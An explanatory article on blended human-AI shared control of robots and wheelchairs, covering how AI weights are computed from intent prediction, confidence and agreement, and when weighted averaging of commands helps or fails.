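# Blended human-AI control: how human and AI actions are weighted, and when averaging them goes wrong

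## What is blended control, and what exactly is combined?

In blended control, a person and an AI system operate one machine at the same time. Each proposes an action, and the machine carries out a weighted average of the two. For example, if a wheelchair user pushes the joystick straight ahead while the navigation software proposes a left turn, the chair turns left less sharply than the software proposed. Blending is one form of shared autonomy, the general term for joint control of a machine by a person and an AI system. Many engineers call shared autonomy "shared control".

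The most common applications in shared autonomy research are robots that help people with disabilities and general-purpose robot arms. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, sorted 195 papers on shared autonomy that appeared in three general robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Of these, 49 concerned assistive robots, 46 general manipulation, 35 medical robots and 20 navigation, while fewer covered drones, factories and space. Blending was the main technique in 32 papers, second only to numerical optimisation with 41. The survey left out specialised journals, so it probably understates fields that have their own, such as driving. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, lists cars and forklifts among the uses of shared control and describes the weighted average as widespread in assistive wheelchairs. Farhadi, Rabiee and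 colleagues (2025) review brain-computer interfaces and rehabilitation robots in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*. Heavy machinery is a newer possible application.

### One cycle of the loop

A blended controller repeats a short cycle many times a second. Trautman divides the cycle into four steps: collecting the latest data, computing the AI's action, computing the weights, and computing the average. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a robot arm built at Carnegie Mellon University. A person steers the arm with a gamepad while a vision-language-action model works on the same task. This large pretrained model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motions.

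The computer first reads the gamepad, the cameras and the position of the arm. The model supplies its proposal as seven numbers: three for moving the robot's hand, three for rotating it and one for the gripper. The gamepad yields numbers in the same units. A weighting rule (the research literature calls it the arbitration function) then sets the AI weight α, a number from 0 to 1. Finally the computer combines the two proposals and sends the result to the arm:

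a = (1 − α) · human + α · AI

α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the AI does. In the simplest blending rule Zhou and colleagues tried, α is 0.5 when the person moves the stick and 1 when the stick is at rest, so the AI acts alone when the person lets go. More complex rules vary α continuously.

This loop ran 20 times a second in simulation and 15 times a second on the real arm. The model ran more slowly, producing a new plan of ten actions about three times a second in simulation. The computer worked through each plan one action at a time, blending each action with the person's input at that moment. The human part of the blend is therefore always current, while the AI part may be based on camera images a third of a second old or more.

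For example, suppose the robot's hand hovers over a table and the person commands 10 centimetres per second to the right. The AI commands 6 to the right and 8 away from the person, toward a cup. If α is 0.25, the rightward speed becomes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9, and the speed away from the person becomes 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2. The hand moves mostly as the person asked, with a slight drift toward the cup.

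The result lies between the two commands for a reason that is easier to see once the equation is rearranged:

a = human + α · (AI − human)

The blended action lies a fraction α of the way from the person's action to the AI's, so with α = 0.25 it is a quarter of the way along. Because α stays between 0 and 1, the blended action is always on the straight line segment between the two. Mathematicians call this kind of average, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, a convex combination.

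Trautman's practical reason for making the weights sum to 1 is that it limits the size of the blended command. In the example, both commands have a speed of 10 centimetres per second, and the blend has a speed of about 9.2. Adding the two commands without weights would move the hand at almost 18, much faster than either command specified.

Real systems depart slightly from this scheme. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate α for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely command all three at once. The whole action can then leave the straight line between the person's action and the AI's, though each of its three parts still lies between theirs. Orientations form a curved space in which ordinary averaging is only approximate, so *BlenDAgger* blends the small changes of orientation within one step, where the curvature has little effect.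 Zhou and colleagues keep the gripper out of the blend because it is meant to be either open or closed. The person can toggle it, and on the real arm the model cannot undo that choice until five seconds have passed.

### Where the two inputs meet

The quantities in the equation can be velocities, positions or forces, as Farhadi and colleagues point out, and the choice changes what the person experiences.

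The most direct option is to combine motor commands. The person, using a stick, and the AI each set how fast the machine should move right now, and the average goes to the motors, as in the example above.

A system can also average target positions, as the best-known formulation of blending did. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), a camera tracked the user's body to get an arm posture, which served as the human input. The AI's input was the posture it predicted the robot should take next on the way to the object the user seemed to want. The robot moved to a posture between the two. *Programming by Demonstration for Shared Control with an Application in Teleoperation* (Zeestraten, Havoutis and Calinon, 2018) refined the idea by giving each target a separate confidence level for each direction. If the AI has high confidence in a tool's height but low confidence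 in its sideways position, it then dominates only the height.

On a shared handle or steering wheel, the human and AI inputs are combined as forces. A motor inside the handle pushes toward the position the AI favours, the person pushes as they see fit, and the machine follows the handle. The handle combines the forces physically, so no software needs to compute an average. The machine is in effect autonomous if the motor is too strong to resist, and under manual control if the person cannot feel the motor. Zeestraten and colleagues built both this version and one that averages target positions. They explain that a person holding the motorised handle feels what the AI is contributing, and the handle's position always corresponds to the robot's. When the computer averages positions after the interface, the position of the person's hand may not match the robot's.

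The highest level is the goal. *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* (Jiang, Warnell and Stone, 2021) describes software for a simulated wheelchair that turns the joystick angle into a point two metres from the chair, where the user apparently wants to go. The software then shifts that point away from nearby obstacles, taking the user's recent steering into account, and passes it to a path planner that alone controls the wheels. This "goal blending" is not strictly a weighted average, because the software slides the user's point along a line, up to a maximum distance, to the spot with the lowest obstacle cost. The planner runs about 20 times a second, so the user's steering still affects the chair quickly.

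Takeover is another common arrangement that can look like blending from the outside, but one party has full control at a time. In a version Zhou and colleagues tested, any movement of the stick sets α, the model's weight, to 0, and releasing the stick returns α to 1. Each motion therefore comes entirely from the person or the model, whereas a blended motion usually matches neither the person's input nor the model's output.

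When a person approves AI proposals, they contribute a decision rather than a motion command, so there is no second command to average with the AI's. Dragan and Srinivasa mention a similar mode in an experiment by You and Hauser, in which users only clicked on the goal and the robot did the rest. In both cases, the person decides whether or where the machine moves, but not how it moves from one instant to the next.

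Engineers also give the person and the computer different parts of a task. For example, the person positions a drill while the computer keeps it perpendicular to the wall. In the equation, α is then 0 for some of the numbers and 1 for others.

### Takeovers, fields and guides as blends

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 paper is best known for the broader claim that many older kinds of robot assistance, which engineers had developed separately, are blends that differ only in what the AI proposes and how the system sets α.

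Some robots let the person steer the hand until it is close to an object, then complete the grasp themselves. This takeover is a simple case of blending in which α, the weight on the robot's action, jumps from 0 to 1 at a certain distance.

Repulsive fields help a robot avoid obstacles by treating each obstacle as if it pushed the robot away, more strongly at close range. The push is the AI's action, and a constant α weights it against the person's command. Adding k times the push to the person's command gives motion in the same direction as a blend with α = k/(1 + k), differing only in speed.

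Guiding paths, which engineers call virtual fixtures, work like a ruler guiding a pencil. The AI's action is the person's own command with the sideways part removed. Averaging the two, with weight α on the AI's action, leaves movement along the path unchanged and multiplies sideways movement by 1 − α, so a higher α allows less of it. With α = 0.8, a person who pushes 10 units along the path and 5 to the side moves 10 along and 1 to the side.

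*Trading Transparency for Stability* (2026) applies the same construction to remote-controlled robots that open the doors of furniture not fixed in place, where too much force in the wrong direction is a problem. The controller caps the force, and the paper proves that this cap is a blend when a command exceeds exactly one limit. The AI's command is the operator's with the component that exceeds the limit set to zero. The AI's weight, α, is the excess divided by the commanded force, or 0 below the limit. If an operator commands 10 newtons where the limit is 8, α is 0.2 and the robot applies 8 newtons.

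The claim establishes less than it may seem to, because anyone free to choose the AI's action after the fact can write any behaviour as a blend, by calling the behaviour itself the AI's action and setting α to 1. The claim is informative when the AI's action is defined independently of the result, as a push away from an obstacle or a planned grasp is. Even then, being able to describe a behaviour as a blend does not show that averaging is the right thing to do.

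Earlier studies had disagreed about what people want. In a study by You and Hauser, users preferred the fully autonomous mode, while in one by Kim and colleagues, they preferred manual control. Describing every method in the same form let Dragan and Srinivasa change the weighting rule separately from the difficulty of the task and the accuracy of the AI's guess, and test which of these mattered.

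### From cranks to pretrained models

Dragan and Srinivasa trace assistance of this kind to 1963, when Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even when the operator's movements were imprecise. A crank handle can only move in a circle, so a machine that uses this constraint can correct the operator's hand when it strays from that path.

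According to Hagenow and colleagues, the term "shared control" originated in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to describe systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and adjusted the commands to fit. Signal delays and poor sensing made direct control of distant robots impractical, and full autonomy was not yet possible. Repulsive fields and virtual fixtures came later, with Louis Rosenberg introducing virtual fixtures in 1993. The term "shared autonomy" dates from the same period, when the robot in the German space experiment ROTEX made small sensor-guided corrections itself, for instance while turning a shaft.

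Many early systems switched between manual and autonomous modes. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) recounts that these transitions were abrupt and could disorient users. Later designs adjusted the weight continuously, and Dragan and Srinivasa's equation gave this practice its standard form. They expanded the argument in a journal article, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), which tied blending to intent prediction, the AI's estimate of the person's goal. Most earlier systems had assumed that the robot knew the goal. In 2015 Trautman, who was arguing against the method, called it a de facto standard.

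In 2026 the AI is often a large model that was not designed for shared control. Zhou and colleagues' system averages the person's command with the finished output of such a model, which requires no retraining and no list of possible goals. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the person's joystick command to steer the model as it generates an action, so the output already reflects the person's input.

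Smith and colleagues instead use blending to produce training data. Robots commonly learn from corrections in which a person takes over completely when the robot errs. Smith and colleagues blended the person's correction with the robot's own action and trained the robot on the result. On two tasks with a real robot arm, robots trained this way later had success rates, when acting on their own, at least 30 percentage points higher than robots trained on full takeovers. But two of the authors supplied those corrections, and the gains were smaller when novices supplied them.

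## How does the system decide how much weight each party gets?

A blended controller recomputes the AI weight α in every cycle, and engineers have never agreed on a formula for it. Trautman noted in 2015 that much research on shared control consisted of new heuristics for computing this number. Li, Bowman and Zhang observed in *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (2020) that researchers mostly choose their weighting rules by intuition and that published rules contradict one another.

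In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on how well the AI predicts the person's intent. Many rules follow this principle, so the quality of the prediction limits how well they can work.

### Predicting the goal

Intent prediction usually starts with a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table that a robot hand could grasp. The software gives each goal a probability and updates it as the person steers. The AI then typically proposes the next step toward the most probable goal.

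The simplest method picks the goal closest to the hand's current position. Dragan and Srinivasa called this "amnesic" prediction, because it ignores how the hand got there. Their alternative uses the whole path so far. It assumes that people move fairly efficiently, so that a path toward a given goal becomes exponentially less likely as its cost grows. The cost can be the length of the path or some other measure of effort. Bayes' rule then converts the probability of the path given a goal into the probability of a goal given the path. In its simplified form, the score of a goal G is

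score(G) = P(G) · exp(−detour)

detour = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

P(G) is the goal's probability before the person moved. The detour is the extra cost of reaching G through the current position instead of directly. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores turns the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a robot hand starts at the edge of a table and the person moves it 20 centimetres straight ahead. Cup A is now 15 centimetres to the right of the hand, and cup B is 30 centimetres further ahead. Amnesic prediction picks cup A because it is closer. But the direct route from the start to cup A is only 25 centimetres, while the route through the hand's current position is 20 + 15 = 35 centimetres, a detour of 10 centimetres. For cup B the detour is zero. If both cups were equally likely beforehand and each cup's score is exp(−detour/10), with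 the detour in centimetres, cup A scores exp(−1) = 0.37 and cup B scores exp(0) = 1. The probability of cup B is therefore 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%.

Position alone does worse because a hand on its way to a distant object often passes nearer ones. Dragan and Srinivasa compared this amnesic method with the path-based one on recorded movements of eight users reaching for the farther of two objects. The path-based method identified the right object for much more of each movement, while the amnesic one typically switched to it only at the very end. This layout put the amnesic method at a disadvantage, since it would nearly always have been right if the users had wanted the closer object. The path-based method still did better after the researchers allowed for that.

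Predicting the user's goal from their path has weaknesses. If two objects are in line with the hand's starting point, a straight path fits both equally well until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a slight wobble tips the prediction toward the farther one. Real users also don't always take short paths, and some moved the arm one joint at a time. Users steered less precisely when the robot did most of the work, which made their goals harder to predict.

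Later systems add other evidence. The software in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* multiplies each goal's previous probability by two numbers, which measure how well the joystick direction and the person's gaze fit that goal. With six candidate objects, it took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence in one of them. Li and colleagues also combine eye and hand movements, because the eyes reach the target earlier but wander, while the hand gives steadier but later evidence. *I See What You Want* (2026) describes newer methods that infer intent from video of the robot's recent movements. It also points out that one action can serve different goals, since a person might lift a cup to drink from it or to clear the table.

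The system does not need a fixed list of goals in advance. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025) used a camera on the robot's wrist to find graspable objects as they appeared. *GUIDER* (2026) also finds grasp targets in the scene, and it continually updates a probability for each one, taking into account which grasps are feasible.

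### Turning a prediction into a weight

A fixed weight needs no prediction. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (Pappas, Chiou and colleagues, 2020) sets α to 0.5 for a simulated disaster-response robot and describes the value as chosen heuristically. If the operator commands 0.8 metres per second and the obstacle-avoidance software commands 0.4, the robot drives at 0.6. If the two command equal speeds in opposite directions, it stops. A fixed weight is easy for a person to learn, but it gives the AI the same influence whether its proposal is good or bad.

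Dragan and Srinivasa's best-known measure of confidence is closeness to the predicted goal:

confidence = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here d is the distance to the goal and D is the distance beyond which the AI does not help. In the cup example, with D set to 40 centimetres, confidence in cup B is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. The simplest rule uses this confidence as α, on the reasoning that a goal is more likely to be the right one the closer the hand is to it. But the hand can also be close to the wrong goal. With amnesic prediction, the system would have chosen cup A, 15 centimetres away, and set α to 0.63 for the wrong cup.

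Another option is to use the goal's probability. With n possible goals, a probability of 1/n represents no information, so a rule can rescale the probability P to run from 0 to 1:

α = (nP − 1)/(n − 1)

For two cups and P = 0.73, α is 0.46. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) shows that engineers still use blending in which α rises with confidence in the most likely goal. It adds that the person usually cannot see the probabilities behind the robot's behaviour.

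Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, takes all the goals into account. It is highest when every goal is equally likely and zero when one goal is certain. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control* divides the entropy by its maximum to get a number H between 0 and 1, and sets the AI's share to 1 − H. For probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, H is 0.84 and the AI's share is only 0.16, about a third of what the previous formula gives for the same prediction. With six objects, one at 90% and the others at 2% each, the share is 0.73. The software plans a motion that balances distance from the person's commanded position against distance from the likely goals, using H and 1 − H as the weights. This is not strictly an average of two commands, but without obstacles or speed limits, the best position would be the weighted average.

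Twenty people used this system to pick objects out of a crowded bin. They took 4.4 seconds per object, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds under two rules based on distance. The faster distance rule was given the target in advance but helped only once the hand was near it, so part of the new system's gain probably came from helping earlier. The slower one weighed distances to all the objects and sometimes pulled toward the wrong one. Only the new system used gaze tracking, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the entropy rule. Participants rated the new system and the faster distance rule about equally for control and predictability.

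### When the goal is not on the list

Goal probabilities have a serious flaw because they must add up to 1 across the goals the software knows. Suppose it knows only two goals, cup A and cup B, and a person steers toward a sink. The movement fits both cups badly, but if it fits cup B a hundred times better than cup A, cup B gets a probability of 99%. A rule based on probability then gives the AI nearly full control, and the AI steers toward cup B instead of the sink.

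Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, replaced the comparison between goals with a test of whether the best one explains the person's input at all. For each goal, the software computes

β = (number of time steps × number of dimensions of movement) / (2 · (λ + detour))

where λ is a small constant and the detour is the same quantity as before. A large detour makes β small. Dividing by elapsed time matters because even a person heading for a known goal accumulates small errors. The AI weight is then

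α = 1 − min(1, 1/β)

After ten steps of movement in three dimensions, if λ and the detour add up to 5, β is 3 and α is 0.67. If they add up to 20, β is 0.75 and α is 0, so the person has full control.

Zurek and colleagues first replayed an ideal movement toward an unlisted goal. A rule based on probability soon gave the robot full control, while their new rule would have left control with the person throughout. They then tested 11 people with a simulated arm. When the goal was on the list, the new rule did about as well as the closeness rule. When the goal was not on the list, people using the new rule made smaller errors and needed fewer key presses than with the closeness rule, and did about as well as with no assistance. Such a rule cannot do better than no assistance by itself, because it only withdraws help. The system could also learn the missing goal from five demonstrations and assist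 with it later.

The method does not reliably distinguish a new goal from poor steering. A person with a severe tremor may reach for a cup on the list of goals along a path that fits no goal well, and would then lose assistance when they need it most. Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that very noisy input could have this effect.

### Caps and ways to break away

Some designers limit α however confident the AI is. Belsare and colleagues cap it at 0.8, citing earlier findings that users like to keep control and correct the robot. Below the cap, α rises with a confidence score:

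confidence = 0.3 · agreement + 0.7 · exp(−d)

Agreement is 1 when the person pushes straight toward the object at full strength and −1 when they push straight away from it at full strength. At a distance of 0.1 in the formula's units, the score is 0.93 for pushing toward the object and 0.33 for pushing away. The weights 0.3 and 0.7 came from a small pilot study.

Capping the AI's weight, α, at 0.8 keeps the person's influence above zero but does not give them a veto. If both parties command 10 centimetres per second in opposite directions and α is 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, so the hand moves in the AI's direction at 6 centimetres per second. To stop it, the person would have to command four times the AI's speed. In practice, Belsare and colleagues' score falls when the person resists, which lowers α and so gives the person protection beyond the cap.

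*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (2015) describes a robotic arm for people using a brain-computer interface. Its designers set a minimum human share to suit each user's needs and ability. If that minimum is 0.3, the AI's share, α, cannot exceed 0.7. They also added a break-away rule, which increases the human share when the person's command differs greatly from the AI's.

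Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, under blending, some command from the person will always move the machine, except in two cases. In the first, the AI always pushes directly against the person with exactly enough weight to cancel their command. In the second, the AI has full weight and proposes no movement. The proof does not guarantee that the machine will go where the person wants.

### Obstacles and agreement

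Other rules need no estimate of the goal. On a wheelchair, the main danger may be a collision. Ezeh, Trautman and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing shared control approaches for alternative interfaces*, used

α = exp(−C · clearance)

for a simulated one. Clearance runs from 0, when an obstacle is immediately ahead, to 1, when the way is free. The constant C sets how quickly the AI's influence fades with distance. With C = 5, α is 0.007 at full clearance, 0.61 at a clearance of 0.1 and 1 at zero. Ezeh and colleagues tuned C so that the path planner had nearly all the control near obstacles.

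Their formula measures clearance along the planner's route rather than the person's. Taken literally, this means α may stay low while the person drives straight at a post, if the planner has found a clear way around it. Measuring clearance along the person's route would avoid this.

Zhou and colleagues, who blend gamepad commands with those of a large pretrained robot model, tested a rule based on the angle θ between the two commands:

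α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

The cosine is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

| Angle between the commands | cos θ | AI weight α |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.953 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.047 |
| 180° | −1 | 0.002 |

This rule works well when the person and the model clearly disagree. A person who pushes directly against the model's motion gets almost complete control at once, without the software having to infer what they want.

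At right angles, however, the rule averages the two commands equally. If the person commands 10 centimetres per second forward and the model commands 10 to the left, the hand moves diagonally, 5 forward and 5 to the left. Neither party proposed that direction, and the formula includes no check that it is sensible. The weight α also changes fastest near right angles, from 0.74 at 80 degrees to 0.26 at 100, so a small movement of the thumb can shift about half the control from one party to the other.

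The cosine depends only on direction, so a person who wants to go the same way as the model but more slowly still counts as agreeing completely. If they command 2 centimetres per second and the model commands 10, α is 0.998 and the hand moves at nearly 10. Pushing the stick more gently has almost no effect. To slow the hand down, the person has to push in a different direction from the model or directly against it.

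### Combining rules, and where they conflict

Designers often multiply several confidences so that the AI has a large weight only when all of them are high. Smith and colleagues multiply a term for agreement by a term for the robot's confidence in its own action. The confidence is low when the camera images look unlike the robot's training data. Each term has the form

f(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−10 · (w − M − 0.5)))

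where w is the agreement (the cosine) or the confidence, and M is how hard the person pushes, from 0 to 1. Pushing harder lowers both terms. With perfect agreement, full confidence and a gentle push of 0.3, each term is 0.88 and α is 0.78. With a push of 0.5, each term is 0.5 and α is 0.25. At right angles, even the gentle push brings α down to about 0.0003, so this rule avoids the equal average that Zhou and colleagues' formula produces. The software then averages each new α with the previous one, to keep control from shifting too suddenly.

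Smith and colleagues measured how long a robot took, in a simulated coffee-making task, to come within 20% of the direction and speed the person commanded. The median was 1.15 seconds with a fixed weight of 0.5, 0.85 seconds when the weight depended only on agreement, 0.33 seconds when it depended only on the robot's confidence, and 0.20 seconds with the full rule. A complete takeover took 0.15 seconds. A well-designed blend can therefore return control almost as fast as a takeover, at least in this task.

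Many rules raise α as the hand nears the target, because the goal is then clearer, while others lower it, because small errors in the robot's sensors and motors matter more at close range. Li and colleagues account for both effects by multiplying confidence in the goal, which rises on approach, by confidence in the robot's accuracy, which falls. The resulting α follows a bell-shaped curve that is low far from the target, highest partway there and low again at the end. In one of their settings, confidence in accuracy is 0.45 at 2 centimetres from the target. If confidence in the goal is 0.95 there, α is 0.43.

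In a simulation, a person and a robot brought a screwdriver to bolts, with errors of different sizes in the robot's guess of which bolt was the target and its estimate of that bolt's position. When the position estimate was wrong, the rule that gave the robot more weight near the target succeeded less than 20% of the time, because the robot held the tool at the wrong spot. The bell-shaped rule had or tied for the best success rate in every condition. But when both kinds of error were small, the rule that gave the robot most weight far from the target was faster. The best rule therefore depends on what the AI tends to get wrong, and a designer has to measure that before choosing.

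Multiplication suits conditions that must all hold before the AI should help, but it is a poor way to include a safety rule, since any low factor can cancel it. Suppose a person pushes a robot hand toward a shelf, with a clearance of 0.05, while the AI proposes moving back and to the side, at 120 degrees to the person's command. Under the agreement rule, α is 0.05, because disagreement counts as a sign that the AI is wrong. Under the obstacle rule with C = 5, α is 0.78, because a nearby obstacle counts as a sign that the person needs help. Either could be right, since the person may be reaching for something on the shelf or may have misjudged the distance. Multiplying the two values gives 0.04, which is almost the same as using the agreement rule alone.

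Even without a hazard, the AI's share depends heavily on the rule. In the cup example, it is 0.16 under the entropy rule, 0.25 under the closeness rule and 0.46 under the probability rule. Under the agreement rule, it is 0.998 if the person keeps pushing straight toward cup B and the AI proposes the same direction.

### Timid and aggressive assistance

After choosing a measure of confidence, a designer must still decide how strongly α should respond to it. Dragan and Srinivasa tested two versions in an influential early experiment in 2012. Both measured confidence by closeness to the predicted object. The "timid" version raised α gradually with confidence, up to a maximum below full control. The "aggressive" version took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold.

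Eight students used their own arm movements to control a robot arm and grasp one of two objects. Each student tried both versions in all four combinations of an easy or hard task and a right or wrong prediction. In the hard tasks, the object was at the limit of what the user could reach through the interface. The researchers ensured right predictions by giving the robot the target. To produce wrong ones, they had the user aim for the farther object while the robot predicted the closer one, until the user's movements made the true target the closer one.

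The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds over right ones, hard tasks added 22.9 over easy ones, and aggressive assistance added 19.4 over timid assistance. The figure for aggressive assistance is misleading by itself, because the experiment made the robot wrong in half the trials. Timid assistance was faster on both easy and hard tasks when the prediction was wrong. When it was right, the two were about equal on easy tasks, but aggressive assistance was faster for every user on hard ones. Dragan and Srinivasa calculated that aggressive assistance would save time overall only if the robot was wrong in less than 16% of cases.

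This threshold was estimated from eight people using one robot, and it depends on how serious the errors were in that experiment. More wrong guesses would be acceptable from a robot that recovers from them quickly. Recovery was possible here because users who saw the arm heading the wrong way pushed against it, which lowered the robot's confidence and returned control to them.

The results also suggested why users had preferred autonomy in You and Hauser's study but manual control in Kim and colleagues' study. Users largely preferred whichever mode saved them time. They favoured aggressive assistance on hard tasks when the robot was right, and were split on easy ones. You and Hauser had set a hard planning problem, while Kim and colleagues had used simpler grasping tasks.

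### Learned and personal weights

Oh (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation*, argues that it is hard to write a weighting rule that is neither too timid nor too aggressive, partly because confidence estimates are noisy. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) adds that writing a rule by hand takes ingenuity and task-specific knowledge. Both describe learning the weights from experience as an alternative.

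Oh trained a neural network to set the weights by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The software works out what the AI would do for each possible goal and checks whether those actions point the same way. If they do, the AI can help without knowing the goal. If they diverge, the person has reached a decision point, and the reward encourages the network to give them more control. In the cup example, the directions to the two cups are about 37 degrees apart at the start and 90 degrees apart once the hand has moved 20 centimetres, so the person's share should grow. A rule based on closeness would instead reduce the person's share as the hand approaches the cups. Oh compared the trained networks using simulated users, so it remains unclear how well people would adapt to weights they cannot easily predict.

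Other systems adjust α to the person or the conditions. Farhadi and colleagues list designs that vary it according to force or with fuzzy logic, which computes with graded conditions such as "fairly close". An early example of a setting for the individual user is the minimum human share in the brain-computer interface arm. Smith and colleagues used the same settings for everyone but suggest that future systems could learn them for each operator.

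To have a system learn a weight for each user, designers must decide what it should optimise. Gopinath and colleagues studied 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, and found that some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance, according to Zhou and colleagues. Software that minimised these participants' completion times would give the AI more weight than they wanted. In *Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input* (2025), participants rated a learned assistant as giving more help than manual control and less than full autonomy, and the level of help did not differ significantly from the level they said they preferred.

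People can also set the weight directly. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), participants could change the AI's share at any point during a task. The system then doesn't need to infer their preferences, but they have one more thing to control, which may burden someone who already finds the machine hard to steer.

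## When is a weighted average the best action?

Every weighting rule assumes that some average of the two actions is worth executing. The best argument for this, from statistics, is that when a person and an AI aim at the same correct action and miss it for unrelated reasons, averaging partly cancels their errors.

### How errors cancel

Suppose a wheelchair should head straight for a doorway. A tremor throws off the user's steering and sensor noise throws off the AI's proposal, each to the left as often as to the right. The variance of either party's error is then the average of its square. Let both variances be 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 degrees. If the errors at some moment are e₁ and e₂, an equal average is off by (e₁ + e₂)/2, and the square of that is

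(e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/4

Over many moments, e₁² and e₂² each average 4. If the errors are unrelated, the product e₁e₂ averages 0 because its positive and negative values cancel. The variance of the blend is therefore (4 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2, half the variance of either party alone.

Averaging helps less when the two parties tend to make the same mistakes. A remote operator and an AI that both rely on one blurry camera may misjudge the doorway in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, e₁e₂ averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, and the variance of the blend is (4 + 6.4 + 4)/4 = 3.6, only a tenth less than each party's variance of 4.

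Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated such correlations for a different task, classifying 4,800 noisy images. Judgments correlated at about 0.4 between a person and a neural network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. In the wheelchair example, a correlation of 0.4 would give the blend a variance of 2.8, and 0.7 would give 3.4. The figures may not carry over to steering or to newer networks, but they show why a person and a machine can make a better pair than two people of similar skill.

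Averaging can also reduce bias, a consistent error in one direction, but only if the parties' biases differ. If the user and the AI both steer 3 degrees too far to the right, their average is also 3 degrees too far to the right. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021), a theoretical study of forecasts that combine people and algorithms, calls it a strong assumption that biases scatter around zero.

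### Deriving the blend

The person and the AI are rarely equally accurate, and weighting them equally can then give a worse result than using the better one alone. Suppose their errors are unrelated, and the person's heading is typically off by 10 degrees (a variance of 100) and the AI's by 5 degrees (a variance of 25). An equal average has a variance of (100 + 25)/4 = 31.25, which is worse than the AI's 25. When errors are unrelated, an equal average beats the more accurate party only if the other party's variance is less than three times as large.

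In 2015, Trautman showed which weights are best, by starting from a more general model and asking when it reduces to a blend. The model is a joint probability distribution, which gives a score to every pair of actions, one for the person and one for the AI. For a single heading, it amounts to

score(h, r) = P(h) · P(r) · exp(−(h − r)²/(2γ))

Here h is a heading the person might intend, and P(h) is its probability given their control inputs. The AI's heading is r, and P(r) is high for headings that are safe and efficient. The last factor is 1 when the two headings match and falls as they diverge, and the constant γ sets how quickly it falls. The controller finds the pair (h, r) with the highest score and executes r. Trautman's full version scores whole trajectories and includes the predicted movements of people nearby.

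To get from this model to a blend, Trautman takes the person's input literally, so that h is the heading the joystick indicates and P(h) drops out. P(r) becomes a single bell-shaped curve with its peak at the AI's proposed heading m and a variance of v. If the real curve has another shape, a standard technique called Laplace's approximation fits a bell curve to its peak. The score is now

score(r) = exp(−(r − h)²/(2γ)) · exp(−(r − m)²/(2v))

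Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the score is highest where

(r − h)²/γ + (r − m)²/v

is smallest. At that point the derivative with respect to r is zero, which means that (r − h)/γ + (r − m)/v = 0. Solving for r gives

r = v/(v + γ) · h + γ/(v + γ) · m

This is exactly the blending equation, with α = γ/(v + γ).

Each party's weight depends on the other's uncertainty. The person's weight rises with v, the variance of the AI's heading, and the AI's weight rises with γ. γ acts as the variance of the person's input, because tying the machine loosely to an exact input has the same effect as treating the input as noisy. If the model also gives the person's intention a normal distribution, the variance of that distribution adds to γ.

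Suppose the person steers toward 20 degrees with a variance of 100 and the AI proposes 10 degrees with a variance of 25. The person's weight is 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, the AI's weight α is 0.8, and the machine heads for 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 degrees. The sum to be minimised is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8 at 12 degrees, compared with 1 at the AI's heading, 1.25 at the midpoint and 4 at the person's heading. If the errors are unrelated, the blend has a variance of 20, which is lower than the AI's 25 even though the person is much less accurate.

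The best α depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so choosing a fixed α means assuming something about that ratio. A constant α of 0.5, as on Pappas and colleagues' disaster-response robot, is right if the person and the software are equally accurate. The maximum of 0.8 that Belsare and colleagues set to keep the user in control is right if the person's variance never exceeds four times the AI's. Every α between 0 and 1 is optimal for some ratio, so showing that a particular blend is good requires measuring the variances.

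People seem to combine evidence in a similar way. *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics* describes experiments in which people judged the slope of a surface by sight and touch when the two conflicted. They combined the two, giving less weight to the noisier sense. Two people who follow the same moving target with a soft connection between them do much the same with the forces they feel from each other, which helps both follow the target better. *Individuals physically interacting in a group rapidly coordinate their movement* reports that larger groups gain more, and attributes this to how the partners' random errors add up in the combined force. These gains depend on each person feeling what the others are doing, so a software average that returns no force to the user cannot provide that part of the benefit.

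### What the formula requires

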